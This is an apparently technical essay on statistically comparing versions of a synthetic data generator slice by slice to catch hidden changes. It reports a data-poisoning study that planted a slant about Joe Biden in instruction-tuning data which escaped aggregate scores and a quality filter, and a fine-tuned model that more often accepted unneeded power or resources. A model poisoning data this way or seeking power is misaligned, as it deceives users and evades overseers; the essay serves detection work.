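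Results on neighbouring topics did not reveal the change either. In the Joe Biden experiment, Yan and colleagues also tested nine other well-known people. The share of negative answers rose from 0% to 1.5% for Kamala Harris, the closest of the nine to Biden in meaning, and from 35.5% to 36% for Donald Trump. For the other seven, it changed by between −0.9 and +1.4 points. A reviewer who tested "politicians" by checking Harris and Trump would have missed the change in answers about Biden.

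Quality scores on questions about Biden fell by two points, which would have been enough to reveal the problem if those questions were scored separately. The drop is easy to miss in an average. If questions about Biden made up 1% of a test set, the mean quality would drop by 0.01 × 2.0 = 0.02 points, and the overall share of negative answers would rise by less than half a percentage point. Only seven of the 52,002 instructions in the original training data mentioned him, and at that share the mean would drop by about 0.0003 points.

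The same holds for the data that a reviewer would see before training. The model that wrote the slanted answers scored 2.1 points lower on the topic when it followed the slanting instruction than when it answered normally. If we round the drop to 2 points and assume that scores have a standard deviation of 2, the shift within the topic is 1.0 standard deviation. Detecting that shift with 80% power takes about 16 items per version if we compare only items on the topic. If the topic makes up 1% of the dataset and we compare averages over all items, it takes 157,000 items per version, three times as many as the dataset contains.

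To defend against altered training data, Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT rate every training example and discarded those with low ratings, which removed more than 80% of the data. For the negative slant on Biden, the filter cut the share of altered examples from 1% to 0.15%. For a positive slant on him, which lowered the quality of the trained model's answers by only 0.7 points, the share after filtering was 1.14%, because the filter had removed altered and ordinary examples at about the same rate. A reviewer would have to measure sentiment as well as quality to detect both slants.

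The researchers knew which topic to examine because they had altered it themselves. Their results show that a trained model can behave differently on one topic while its general score stays level, but not how often a reviewer who had to search for the topic would find it.

### Variation that synthetic records lose

Synthetic data can also be faulty because its slices are too similar. A Japanese project gives researchers synthetic copies of pupils' study records to protect privacy, and lets them check specific findings against the real records. In *What Fidelity Metrics Miss*, Inoue and Yasutake (2026) compared the real and synthetic versions of four yearly cohorts, each with about 120 pupils and 18 weeks of data, treating each week of the term as a slice.

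The records give each pupil's weekly study time in six parts of the day. Inoue and Yasutake linked two pupils if their patterns for the week were close enough, then counted the separate groups. Averaged over the term, the number of groups was similar in the real and synthetic versions of two of the four cohorts, and less similar in the other two. The count varied much more from week to week in the real cohorts, where its standard deviation was between 40% and 54% of its mean, compared with between 9% and 15% in the synthetic ones. Depending on the cohort, the real percentage was 2.6 to 4.9 times the synthetic one.

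The changes that did appear came in the wrong weeks. The mid-term exam week was always one of the two busiest of the term in the synthetic cohorts, but it ranked between ninth and fifteenth out of 18 weeks in the real ones. The generator probably received the exam dates in its description of the data and produced the pattern one would expect.

Fidelity metrics, which measure how closely synthetic data resembles real data, usually compare summary statistics of each variable, such as its mean and standard deviation. They do not check whether the weeks differ from one another as they should. Inoue and Yasutake infer this from how the metrics work and did not recompute them for these cohorts. An earlier trial on the same platform is consistent with this, since cohorts with similar fidelity scores differed markedly in the share of findings that held up on the real data, which averaged only 36%.

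A week-by-week comparison would have found much of the problem, because average study time also varied far more between weeks in the real data than in the synthetic data. But it would have missed errors in how variables occur together, which a comparison of means cannot detect even within each slice. Real pupils often had no recorded study in any of the six parts of the day in the same week, and this happened more often than it would if the zeros were independent. In two of the four synthetic cohorts, it happened less often than it would if they were independent.

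The researchers report a mistake of their own. Their rule for deciding when two pupils were "close enough" set the average number of groups to a quarter of the cohort in any dataset. When they applied the rule separately to the real and synthetic versions, they found a contrast that reversed under one common threshold. Reviewers of a generator could make a similar mistake by rescaling each version's scores separately, which gives both versions the same mean and erases the difference they were looking for.

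Inoue and Yasutake compared synthetic data with real data, whereas a reviewer compares two synthetic versions. If both versions lack the same variation, a differential test will show no difference. The evidence also comes from one school subject at one institution. Still, when the researchers built synthetic copies of university records that preserved the correlations between weeks, the variation came within 3.5% of the real figure, so synthetic data can pass a check against real data.

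### Is there a controlled test?

In a direct test, researchers would take a working generator, plant known changes in known slices, mix in some harmless edits and give reviewers the output without telling them which was which. They could then count how many planted changes an aggregate comparison and a slice-level comparison each detect, and how many harmless edits each rejects. No published study appears to have done this for a generator that writes text with a language model.

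The nearest equivalent is a simulation of medical tables in *Improving the Generation and Evaluation of Synthetic Data*, a 2025 paper. Each patient has ten characteristics, a randomly assigned treatment and an outcome. The treatment's effect equals the square of one characteristic. It averages 1 over all patients, but it is 0 for a patient whose value is 0 and 4 for one whose value is 2. The researchers made four synthetic datasets of 1,000 records that differed only in how they produced the outcome. Over ten runs, existing metrics did not reliably distinguish the four datasets, although the differences had a large effect on later analyses. A new measure designed around treatment effects ranked all four correctly. The simulation isolates a known change, as a direct test should, but the data are numeric and the paper does not test a slice-by-slice comparison.

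For text, some of the materials already exist. Yan and colleagues paired one set of topic instructions with both ordinary and slanted answers, so a reviewer could treat the two datasets as a baseline and a candidate with one planted change. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a paper on how habits learned in fine-tuning carry over to other contexts, offers another possible starting point. Its generator answers 10,000 user prompts under an instruction based on the Nerdy persona, with an added demand for goblins, and keeps only the answers that mention one. Running the same prompts without that demand or the filter would provide the baseline. Neither source includes harmless edits, which a test would need to measure how often slice-level comparison rejects a good change.

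## How are two versions compared within one slice?

Suppose a reviewer has decided to check whether a candidate version has changed the SQLite items in a text-to-SQL dataset. Choosing such slices and correcting for testing many of them are separate problems from this comparison.

### Giving both versions the same seeds

An item's *seed* is everything the generator receives for it, meaning the conditioning variables and any source text. When both versions use the same seeds, the reviewer can compare their outputs in pairs, which removes the noise from some seeds being harder than others.

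The benefit depends on ρ, the correlation between the paired scores. If each score has a variance of 1, the difference between two unrelated scores has a variance of 2, while the difference within a pair has a variance of 2(1 − ρ). The required sample shrinks by the same factor, 1 − ρ. At a correlation of 0.6 it falls to 40%, so the 63 items per version needed to detect a shift of 0.5 become about 25 pairs. (The formula comes from *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, whose worked example understates the gain. It claims a reduction of one third at a correlation of 0.5, but the formula gives one half.)

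Pairing also helps with yes-or-no results. Suppose a reviewer runs both versions on 200 SQLite seeds and records which items the filter accepts.

| | Candidate's item accepted | Candidate's item rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline's item accepted | 120 | 24 |
| Baseline's item rejected | 10 | 46 |

The acceptance rate falls from 72% to 65%. Treating the two sets of results as separate samples gives a p-value of 0.13. But the versions had the same result on 166 of the seeds, which give no reason to prefer either version. *McNemar's test* uses only the other 34, which split 24 to 10. If the versions were equally good, each of these 34 seeds would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least this uneven would occur 2.4% of the time. The correlation between the paired results is about 0.6.

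The gain from pairing is often smaller. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) compared six open models on 1,497 shared questions. His figures imply that pairing cut the variance by roughly a third, and five of the 15 comparisons between models were significant with or without pairing. Scores from two versions of a generator may correlate even less, because a writing model at high temperature can produce two very different items from one seed.

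Generating several items from each seed and averaging their scores also reduces noise. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 points on HumanEval's 164 programming problems for an unpaired comparison to give a p-value below 0.05. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4. Repeats only reduce the noise from a model answering the same question differently each time, not the noise from the choice of questions. For a fixed number of items, new seeds are therefore at least as good as repeats, but repeats are useful when a slice has few seeds.

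### Comparing the baseline with itself

*evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, warns that two tests of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. So the reviewer should start by comparing two runs of the same version, using the slice's own seeds.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) studies methods that make models cheaper to run. In it, an unmodified model answered 220 prompts twice, and a judge model rated each answer from 1 to 7. The two runs differed by −0.05 points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to +0.08. The per-prompt differences had a standard deviation of 0.94. By the usual formula, detecting a true change of half a point with 80% power would take 7.85 × (0.94/0.5)², or about 28 prompts.

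Kaplan reused the second baseline run by comparing each modified model with the average of the two unmodified answers, which reduced the comparison's variance by about a fifth.

Noise must be measured in each slice because it varies so much between slices. With 40 prompts in each subject, the interval for Kaplan's same-version difference was about ±0.06 points for arithmetic word problems and ±0.40 for a mixture of harder mathematics and programming. The arithmetic interval is narrow partly because the judge had given every unmodified arithmetic answer the top rating, which left no room on the scale to register an improvement.

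A same-version run should take place in the same session as the candidate run. In a later study of fine-tuned models, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) found that readings for an unmodified model varied by up to about 3 percentage points between servers. If a reviewer compares today's candidate with last month's stored baseline output, a difference of that size could come from the server or from an update to a model that another company hosts.

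### When several items share a seed

Many generators produce several items from one seed, such as six questions about one document. Those items tend to be good or bad together, so they provide less information than six items from six documents. With m items per seed and a correlation of r between them, the variance of the mean is 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be for independent items. If r is 0.3, the factor for six items is 2.5, so 300 items from 50 documents give a mean with the same variance as 120 independent items would.

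Treating related questions as independent can make a result look far more precise than it is. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives an example from DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. The *standard error* (the standard deviation of an average) was 0.44 when calculated as if the questions were independent, but 1.34 when shared passages were taken into account.

Pairing removes some of this problem, since a difficult document affects both versions, but it does not help when the change itself affects some seeds more than others. Kaplan's study of fine-tuned models used six paraphrases of each question and found that the variance of paired comparisons was 0.9 to 3.0 times what it would be if the answers were independent. The lowest factor came from a model with no detectable change, and the highest came from the model that had changed most.

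The simplest remedy is to average the paired differences within each seed and treat each average as one observation. A reviewer can also estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole seeds with replacement and recalculating the result each time, as Kaplan did. In both cases the sample size is the number of seeds, so adding another hundred items from the same eight documents leaves it at eight.

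### Choosing what to measure

Because a quality score can miss a change entirely, a reviewer needs several measures, preferably written down before the candidate runs.

| Measure | How a reviewer can compute it | Example of a change it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Item count | Share of seeds that yield an accepted item | A new filter removes half the SQLite items |
| Refusal rate | Share of outputs in which the writing model declines the task | A new writing model refuses ordinary medical questions |
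| Stance | Share of items that a judge labels favourable or hostile to a named person or organisation | Answers about one politician become more flattering |
| Entity and word frequencies | Share of items that contain each name or word | One laptop manufacturer, or the word "goblin", appears more often |
| Length | Number of words per item | Answers for one persona become half as long |
| Factual errors | Share of items that fail when the reviewer runs the code, repeats the calculation or checks a source | A fluent explanation ends with a wrong number |

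For words and names, the share of items that contain the term is usually a better measure than total mentions, because one odd item may repeat a word twenty times. Checking every word in the vocabulary involves thousands of tests, so it needs a correction for multiple testing.

The reviewer should take most of these measurements before the filter runs. After filtering, a pair is complete only if both items passed, so the comparison loses the seeds on which the candidate failed. Automatic retries can have the same effect. Kaplan fine-tuned a model on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful, then asked whether it would accept unneeded power or resources. When the model ran out of space while reasoning, he discarded the attempt and asked again. With this method, he detected no difference from a control model. When he cut the reasoning short and used the resulting answer, the model gave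 the desired answer about 4 points less often than the control. He suspects that discarding the longest attempts hid part of the change. Reviewers can keep the first attempt and count the retries.

### Finding differences that nobody specified

A *two-sample test* checks whether two samples could have come from the same distribution, so the reviewer does not have to name a property in advance. One method, set out in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016), is to train a classifier to tell the samples apart. If it succeeds on texts it has not seen, the versions differ. For paired output the steps are:

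1. Divide the slice's seeds into two halves at random, keeping all the texts from one seed together.
2. Train a classifier on the first half to recognise which version wrote a text.
3. Apply it to the second half and record its accuracy, which is the test statistic. If the versions are identical, the expected accuracy is 50%.
4. Toss a coin for each seed in the second half and, on heads, swap the version labels of its texts. Recalculate the accuracy, and repeat the whole step 999 times.
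5. Count the repetitions with an accuracy at least as high as the real one, add 1 and divide by 1,000.

The result is a *permutation p-value*. If the real accuracy was 57% and four of the 999 repetitions reached it, the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. Swapping labels is valid because, if the versions were identical, each text would be equally likely to come from either.

The test is valid with any classifier, according to *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019), but a weak classifier misses more differences. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) trained two classifiers to tell original texts from paraphrases by GPT-4. They measured how often each classifier ranked a random paraphrase above a random original; guessing would score 50%. A classifier that used only word counts scored 76.2%. A small neural network that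 could also use word order scored 99.0%.

Zhao and colleagues also show why texts from the same seed have to stay together. They randomly divided one blogger's posts into separate sets, which should have been nearly indistinguishable. Yet the neural network scored 52.0% with five passages from each post and 58.6% with 25. They attribute the gap to differences in subject and vocabulary between posts. Two versions that use the same seeds share their subjects, but a classifier could still exploit a seed with texts in both halves.

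Small slices are a problem for this method. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) points out that the texts used for training cannot also be used for the test.

A *kernel two-sample test* needs no training, so it can use all the texts. An embedding model first turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. A function called a kernel then gives every two vectors a similarity. A common choice is

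k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2h²)

This equals 1 when the vectors x and y are identical and approaches 0 as the distance between them grows. The constant h sets how quickly it falls, and a common choice for it is the median distance between texts. The test statistic is the square of the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD:

MMD² = (mean similarity of two baseline texts) + (mean similarity of two candidate texts) − 2 × (mean similarity of a baseline text and a candidate text)

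If the two versions have the same distribution, the three means differ only by chance, so the statistic is close to zero. If the means are 0.62, 0.64 and 0.60, the statistic is 0.62 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.60 = 0.06. Whether 0.06 is large depends on the slice, so the reviewer swaps labels within seeds as before and counts how often the statistic reaches 0.06. The calculation should omit comparisons between two texts from the same seed, because those texts are similar for reasons unrelated to the version.

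With this kernel, the MMD responds to any difference in the distribution of vectors, including a loss of variety that leaves the average text unchanged. But it can only detect what the embedding model represents. If laptop recommendations have nearly the same vector whichever manufacturer they name, the test will probably miss a change of manufacturer. A classifier can learn to detect the name, and the reviewer can then find the change by reading the texts it classified most confidently.

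Label-swapping also gives a p-value for an ordinary measure, such as the difference in mean length. If the two versions differ in spread, however, the rate of false alarms about the mean can be distorted. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), a toolbox for checking medical-image models on subgroups of patients, reduces this problem by dividing the difference by its estimated standard error, both in the real data and in every shuffle.

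Neither of the two-sample tests shows whether the new text is worse. Editing a prompt will often change the wording in every slice, and with enough items the tests will detect the change in each one. The size of the difference is then more useful than the p-value. If the classifier reaches 75% accuracy on SQLite items and about 55% in other slices of the same size, the SQLite items are the ones to read first.

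### When the test finds no difference

A p-value above 0.05 is only weak evidence that nothing has changed, but some published work treats a high p-value as a sign of similarity. *DEREC-SIMPRO* (Kwok, Wang and Cheng, 2024) tests whether pairs of columns in a synthetic table match the original data. One of its measures counts a generator as better than another on a pair of columns if its p-value is higher by more than 1/3. But if two generators both matched the original perfectly, each p-value would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Two independent p-values of that kind have a 44% chance of differing by more than 1/3, so the measure would often rate one generator above another that is equally good.

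An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof, so the reviewer approves a slice only if the data rule out an unacceptably large shift. The reviewer first sets a margin, the largest acceptable shift, then calculates a 90% interval for the shift and checks that it lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at 5%, one against an unacceptable fall and one against an unacceptable rise.

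The 25 pairs that were enough to detect a shift of 0.5 with 80% power are too few for the slice to pass with a margin of 0.2, because the 90% interval runs from −0.29 to +0.29 even if the observed shift is exactly zero. The slice needs about 170 pairs to have an 80% chance of passing when nothing has changed, assuming the same correlation of 0.6.

Equivalence can be hard to show within a single slice. In his study of cheaper inference, Kaplan set an equivalence margin of 0.3 points in advance and compared two sets of answers from the same unmodified model. The two sets passed as equivalent over all 220 prompts. When the five subjects were tested separately, with 40 to 60 prompts each, they passed only in arithmetic. Because the model was the same, the four failures reflect small samples.

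A difference can also be statistically significant and still pass an equivalence test. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, compared each model's accuracy on 900 matched pairs of puzzles. Four models differed significantly between the languages, but by at most 4.8 percentage points, and all four passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points.

The margin is a judgement about how much change is tolerable, and a reviewer who chooses it after seeing the results can make almost any slice pass. Publishing the interval as well lets others apply a stricter margin.

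The result also holds only for the settings used in the test. Kaplan's model whose training data was three-quarters harmful scored within 3 points of its control on the questions about power and resources, so it would have passed a test with a 5-point margin. When he switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning, the gap was 30 points. Reviewers should run both versions with the settings that will produce the real dataset.

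### Keeping a frozen reference

Suppose that each of five successive changes lowers the SQLite scores by 0.1 standard deviations. With 25 pairs, a comparison against the last approved version has about 9% power each time, so all five changes will probably pass, even though together they lower the scores by 0.5 standard deviations. If a reviewer also compares each candidate with the version from before the first change, that comparison reaches 80% power by the fifth change, with the same number of pairs.

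That older version is a *frozen reference*. The same margin should apply to both comparisons. If it applies only to the comparison with the last approved version, five changes that each stay within 0.2 can add up to a shift of 1.0. Some of the accumulated difference will be intentional, because developers also make improvements. When they replace the reference, they should record how far each slice has moved from it.

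Freezing a generator requires a copy of the writing model's weights as well as the prompts, filters and settings. If another company hosts the model and withdraws it, the reviewer has to rely on stored output. The current judge should then rescore the old texts, because a difference between old and new scores could otherwise come from changes in the judge as well as the generator.

With three versions on the same seeds, a reviewer can run separate paired tests or fit a single statistical model with an effect for each version and each seed. Mandujano Reyes recommends the single model. In his first analysis, he included an effect for each subject but mistakenly omitted one for each question, which lost the benefit of pairing. Adding the question effect reduced the standard error of a difference between two models from 0.0157 to 0.0130.

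### Correcting the judge's errors

A judge's random errors are usually a minor source of noise. In Kaplan's study of fine-tuned models, these errors accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability in a comparison, and most of the rest came from the models' own randomness. Running more seeds would therefore improve precision more than using a better judge.

Systematic errors are harder to deal with, but if a judge rates every SQLite item half a point too high, the error cancels when the reviewer subtracts one version's mean from the other's. Kaplan therefore argues that a judge need not be more capable than the model it scores, unless the change falls entirely within the judge's blind spots.

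But some classification errors shrink a difference without hiding it completely, so equal shifts in two slices can look quite different when measured. Kaplan used one model to classify several kinds of reply. It agreed with reviewers on 71 of 72 replies to plainly harmful requests, but it recognised only 77% of answers known to contain harmful medical advice. If such answers rose from 10% to 40% of a slice, that classifier, with no false alarms, would show a rise from 7.7% to 30.8%, which is 23 points instead of 30. In a slice where it recognised only 40% of them, the same change would look like 12 points.

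The judge's error may also differ between versions. The judge may overrate only the candidate if the candidate's writing model comes from the same family as the judge, or if it writes longer answers and the judge favors length. A same-version run cannot reveal this bias, because both sets of output come from one version and are affected equally.

Human labels can correct for all of these errors if reviewers collect them in the slice itself. People who do not know which version wrote which item score a random sample from each version, using the judge's scale. For each version, the reviewer then calculates

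corrected mean = judge's mean over all items + mean of (human score − judge's score) over the labelled items

Suppose the judge gives both versions a mean score of 8.0 over 1,000 SQLite items each, and people score 100 of the items from each version. The human scores average 0.1 below the judge's for the baseline and 0.5 below for the candidate. The corrected means are therefore 7.9 and 7.5, a drop of 0.4 that doesn't appear in the judge's scores. If the standard deviation is 1.0 for scores and 0.5 for the gap between human and judge scores, the standard error of the corrected difference is about 0.08, compared with 0.14 using the human scores alone.

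Labels from the whole dataset are a poor substitute for labels from the slice. If the slice makes up 1% of the items, a random sample of 100 labels will contain about one from it, and the correction will mostly reflect the judge's errors on other topics. Labelling 100 items per version in each of 100 slices would take 20,000 labels. A reviewer with a smaller budget can focus on slices where the judge's scores or one of the two-sample tests show a difference, plus a few chosen at random in case the judge missed a difference elsewhere.

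## Which slices should be tested?

Each tested slice requires generated items, judge scores and sometimes human labels, but a change outside the tested slices can go unnoticed. A reviewer can choose slices based on the generator's conditioning variables, the subjects where a change would do the most harm, and the parts of the generator that the edit touches. The reviewer can then put all remaining items in a residual slice.

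### The generator's own labels

The conditioning variables are the easiest source of slices, because the program has already attached them to each item. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, prefer slices with few conditions, such as "country = Germany and gender = male", because people can understand them quickly. In their example, a model that predicts income from census data has an average loss (a measure of error) of 0.35 over 30,000 people but 0.56 over the 400 with doctorates.

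Some labels are finer than a reviewer needs. The generator in *PILOT* (2025), a paper on steering the style of synthetic text, uses 25 personas and seven types of content, for 175 combinations. The personas include a film critic, a film historian, a film studies scholar and a casual moviegoer. If each of these four has too few items, a reviewer can merge them into one slice.

Labels can also get lost. According to *Columns*, in NVIDIA's NeMo Data Designer documentation, a developer can mark a column as "dropped" to use it during generation but leave it out of the finished dataset. A reviewer who wants to slice by that column has to save it first.

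Slicing by label works only if someone has specified the right categories and the data contain them, as *BehaviorBox* (2025) points out. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (2023) gives an example from updates to a hosted language model that classified comments as toxic or harmless. About 11% of individual predictions got worse, too many to follow up one at a time, but a disproportionate number were for comments about politics or comments that attacked someone's code. If a generator had no label for either category, a person or a search program would have to propose it.

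### Subjects where a change would do most harm

Some subjects should be tested however rarely they come up, such as drug doses, suicide, elections and the developer's own products. Random sampling is a poor way to find them. Yan and colleagues' original dataset had seven instructions about Joe Biden among 52,002, so a random sample of 1,000 has an 87% chance of containing none of them. For subjects this rare, reviewers have to write their own seeds, for example 200 questions about drug doses, and run both versions of the pipeline on them.

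Languages with little training data should also be tested separately. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) describes how a collection advertised as professional work by native speakers can include a language that was added in a later release, translated by machine and checked by one person. The paper therefore audits each language in each dataset separately.

A rough list of slices helps even though nobody can foresee every harmful change. *Model-assisted optimal allocation for planned domains using composite estimation* (Molefe and Clark, 2015) makes the same point about government surveys, where an educated guess at the areas of interest should improve the design even if new needs emerge later.

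### Tracing an edit to the items it affects

The edit itself shows where to look first. In NVIDIA's framework, prompt templates name the columns they use, and the program works out which columns it must generate before each one. A reviewer can follow the same links in the other direction, from an edited line to everything that depends on it:

1. List the lines that differ between the versions, and note which prompt, seed list, filter or setting each belongs to.
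2. Fill in the prompt templates for every combination of conditioning variables under both versions, without calling the writing model. Mark each combination whose prompt differs.
3. Add every later step that uses a changed output. A new question prompt, for example, also affects the answers.
4. Look for steps that process the whole dataset at once. If a filter keeps the best 30% of items, better scores in one topic can push out items from another.

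Greco and colleagues publish a template for requesting a product name, with gaps for the product's category, its subcategory and the customer's age range. If a developer changes the subcategories of one category, step 2 marks only that category's prompts. An edit to a shared component affects more slices. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, the three unsafe topics use the same background context, so editing it affects all three. Each safe topic has its own context, which can be edited without affecting the other topics.

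Tracing helps little when the edited line goes into every prompt. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) studied edits to a program that uses a language model to fix software bugs. One edit changed how the model issues commands and did not mention any particular kind of bug. The success rate on 500 bugs rose from 37.8% to 62.4%, but the failure rate rose in 12 of 60 slices. A reviewer could not have predicted those 12 from the text of the edit. Some of the 12 increases may be due to chance, because the slices averaged about eight bugs each and the study counted any rise in failures as a regression.

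### The residual slice

Some items will belong to none of the named slices, such as those built from user requests with no topic label or those whose label contains a typo. These items form the residual slice, which reviewers should test like any other.

Data outside the named slices can contain real problems even when those slices are well chosen. In *Machine Learning Model Drift Detection Via Weak Data Slices*, Ackerman, Dube and colleagues (2021) used software to find the slices where three classifiers made unusually many errors. Between 5% and 7% of the errors still fell outside all of these slices.

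The residual slice has to stay small to be useful. If a reviewer names only 12 of 50 equally common topics, the residual slice holds 76% of the items and dilutes a change almost as much as the overall average does. Tracking its share between versions is also useful, since a sudden rise may mean the labels no longer fit the data.

### How many slices are there?

Suppose a generator has 50 topics, 20 personas and 10 instruction types, and uses every combination equally often. Fixing one variable gives 50 + 20 + 10 = 80 slices. Fixing two gives 50 × 20 + 50 × 10 + 20 × 10 = 1,700 slices, such as "medicine, written for a nurse". Fixing all three gives 50 × 20 × 10 = 10,000 slices.

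Detecting a shift of 0.5 standard deviations with 80% power takes 63 items per version in each slice, before any correction for testing many slices.

| Slices defined by | Number of slices | Items per version for at least 63 in each |
|---|---|---|
| One variable | 80 | 3,150 |
| Two variables | 1,700 | 63,000 |
| All three variables | 10,000 | 630,000 |

The first total is lower than 80 × 63 because each item counts towards one topic, one persona and one instruction type at once. A balanced sample with 63 items for each of the 50 topics also has about 157 for each persona and 315 for each instruction type.

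The number of possible slices grows quickly as variables are combined, so existing tools set limits. Sutariya and Petersen let users choose a minimum group size and a maximum number of variables to combine. Ackerman and colleagues normally stop at three variables. They tried three-way slices on two of their datasets, but none passed their significance threshold.

### When a slice is too coarse or too fine

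The dilution formula also applies within a slice. If only a fraction f of its items shift by δ, its mean shifts by fδ, and the required sample grows by a factor of 1/f². For example, if an edit lowers the scores of medical calculations by 0.5, and calculations make up a tenth of the medicine items, the mean for medicine falls by only 0.05. Detecting that drop takes about 6,280 medicine items per version, 100 times as many as the 63 calculation items needed when calculations are tested separately.

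A reviewer who does not know which instruction type changed can test all ten within medicine. That takes 630 items, a tenth of 6,280. If all the medicine items had shifted by 0.5, 63 items from the whole topic would have been enough, and testing the ten smaller slices would take ten times as many items as necessary. The reviewer can also pool the 630 items to test the topic as a whole, so a sample large enough for the smaller slices is also large enough for the larger ones.

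Muse and colleagues set a maximum and a minimum size for their slices because large slices hide detail and very small ones produce more results than developers can use. Small slices also have little statistical power. With eight items per version, an unpaired comparison has 80% power only for shifts of about 1.4 standard deviations or more.

### When labels are wrong

Wrong labels dilute a change in the same way. The *precision* p of a slice label is the fraction of items with that label that belong in the slice. If the mislabeled items do not change, a true shift of δ appears as pδ. With a precision of 0.8, a shift of 0.5 appears as 0.4, and the required sample rises from 63 to 98.

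Even a good classifier can have low precision on a rare subject. Suppose 1% of items concern drug doses, and a classifier correctly labels 90% of them but wrongly labels 2% of all other items. Out of 10,000 items, it labels 90 of the 100 that concern doses and 198 that do not. Its precision is 90/288, or 31%. A shift of 0.5 then looks like 0.16, and the required sample rises to about 640 items. It may be cheaper to have a person check the labelled items and remove the wrong ones.

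Labelling errors can also create a difference between versions where none exists. Suppose items wrongly assigned to a slice score one standard deviation lower than items that belong there. If 90% of the items assigned to the slice belong there for the baseline but only 60% for the candidate, the slice mean falls by 0.3 standard deviations even though no item has become worse. Reviewers can avoid this by labelling the seeds, which both versions share, instead of the finished text.

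Labels from the conditioning variables record the requested attributes, which may differ from those of the text the model wrote. If a model does not follow the nurse persona, the slice still correctly shows how items generated with that persona changed, but it may contain little that resembles a nurse's writing.

### How many items to draw from each slice

A *proportional* sample takes items from each slice according to its share of the dataset, while an *equal* sample takes the same number from each. Proportional sampling gives a more precise overall mean when scores vary by the same amount in every slice, but it takes few items from rare slices. *Sample allocation for efficient model-based small area estimation* (Keto and Pahkinen, 2017) warns that it can leave a small group with fewer than two observations, too few to calculate a standard error.

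There are compromises between the two. Keto and Pahkinen describe taking a weighted average of the two sample sizes for each slice. Molefe and Clark use a *power allocation* (the name refers to an exponent, not to statistical power). With slice shares w₁, w₂ and so on, and a total of n items, slice i receives

nᵢ = n × wᵢᵃ / (w₁ᵃ + w₂ᵃ + …)

Setting the exponent a to 1 gives the proportional sample, and setting it to 0 gives the equal one. At 1/2, each slice's sample size is proportional to the square root of its share. The table compares the three allocations for 2,000 items per version, divided among five slices that each have a standard deviation of 1.

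| | Proportional | Square root | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slice with 49% of items | 980 | 700 | 400 |
| Slice with 25% | 500 | 500 | 400 |
| Slice with 16% | 320 | 400 | 400 |
| Slice with 9% | 180 | 300 | 400 |
| Slice with 1% | 20 | 100 | 400 |
| Smallest shift detectable in the 1% slice (80% power) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Smallest shift detectable in the overall mean (80% power) | 0.089 | 0.094 | 0.115 |

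Equal sampling makes the test in the rarest slice more than four times as sensitive, but the overall test about a quarter less sensitive. Molefe and Clark found a similar trade-off in calculations for Switzerland's 26 cantons, whose populations range from 15,000 to 1.23 million. Proportional sampling had 2.1 times the error of equal sampling when every canton's estimate mattered equally and the national one did not matter, but it was close to the best design when the national estimate had very high priority.

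The plain average of an equal sample is misleading, because it gives the 1% slice a weight of 20%. If that slice falls by 0.5 and nothing else changes, the plain average falls by 0.1, although the true overall mean falls by only 0.005. To recover the true mean, the reviewer multiplies each slice's sample mean by its share and adds the results:

estimated overall mean = w₁ × (sample mean of slice 1) + w₂ × (sample mean of slice 2) + …

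*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this estimate is unbiased however the reviewer divides the sample among the slices, as long as every slice contributes at least one randomly chosen item. The formula requires slices that don't overlap. If they do overlap, the reviewer can instead weight each item by 1 divided by its probability of selection.

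The shares also have to describe the filtered dataset. A reviewer who draws equal numbers of seeds can calculate these shares by multiplying each slice's share of the seeds by its acceptance rate, then rescaling the results so they add up to 1. If a topic makes up 2% of the seeds and the filter accepts 16% of its items, compared with 32% overall, the topic's share of the dataset is 1%.

If scores vary more in some slices than in others, the reviewer can also use that to set each slice's sample size. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives *Neyman allocation*, the rule that gives the most precise overall mean. It makes a slice's sample size proportional to the slice's share times its standard deviation. The reviewer has to estimate the standard deviations first, and can do so from a same-version run. Liu and colleagues estimated them with a smaller model and needed on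 average 22.9% fewer expert labels for the same precision.

But Neyman allocation is meant for estimating the overall mean. To detect a fall of the same number of points in every slice, the reviewer should ignore the slices' shares and make each sample proportional to the square of the slice's standard deviation. A slice with twice the standard deviation then gets four times as many items.

### A short fixed list or a broad one

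The main reason to keep the list short is statistical power. With 6,300 items per version, ten non-overlapping slices get 630 items each, enough to detect shifts of about 0.16. With 100 slices, each gets 63 items, and the smallest detectable shift is 0.5. Correcting for multiple tests makes this difference larger. Using the same slices in every review also lets reviewers compare each release with the last and with a frozen reference. If the definition of a slice such as "medicine" changes between reviews, its earlier and later results are no longer comparable.

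A broad list of slices covers more of the places where a change could occur. This matters because tests on neighbouring topics may show almost no sign of the change, as with the slanted answers about Joe Biden.

Reviewers can combine the two by varying the sample size. A fixed list of about ten high-harm subjects gets large samples at every release. The slices that an edit touches get moderate samples, chosen afresh for each edit. All the other single-variable slices get small samples, which are enough to catch large shifts, and the residual slice gets its own sample. When a small sample suggests a problem, the reviewer tests that slice again with newly generated items instead of the same ones, because Sutariya and Petersen warn against picking groups after seeing the results.

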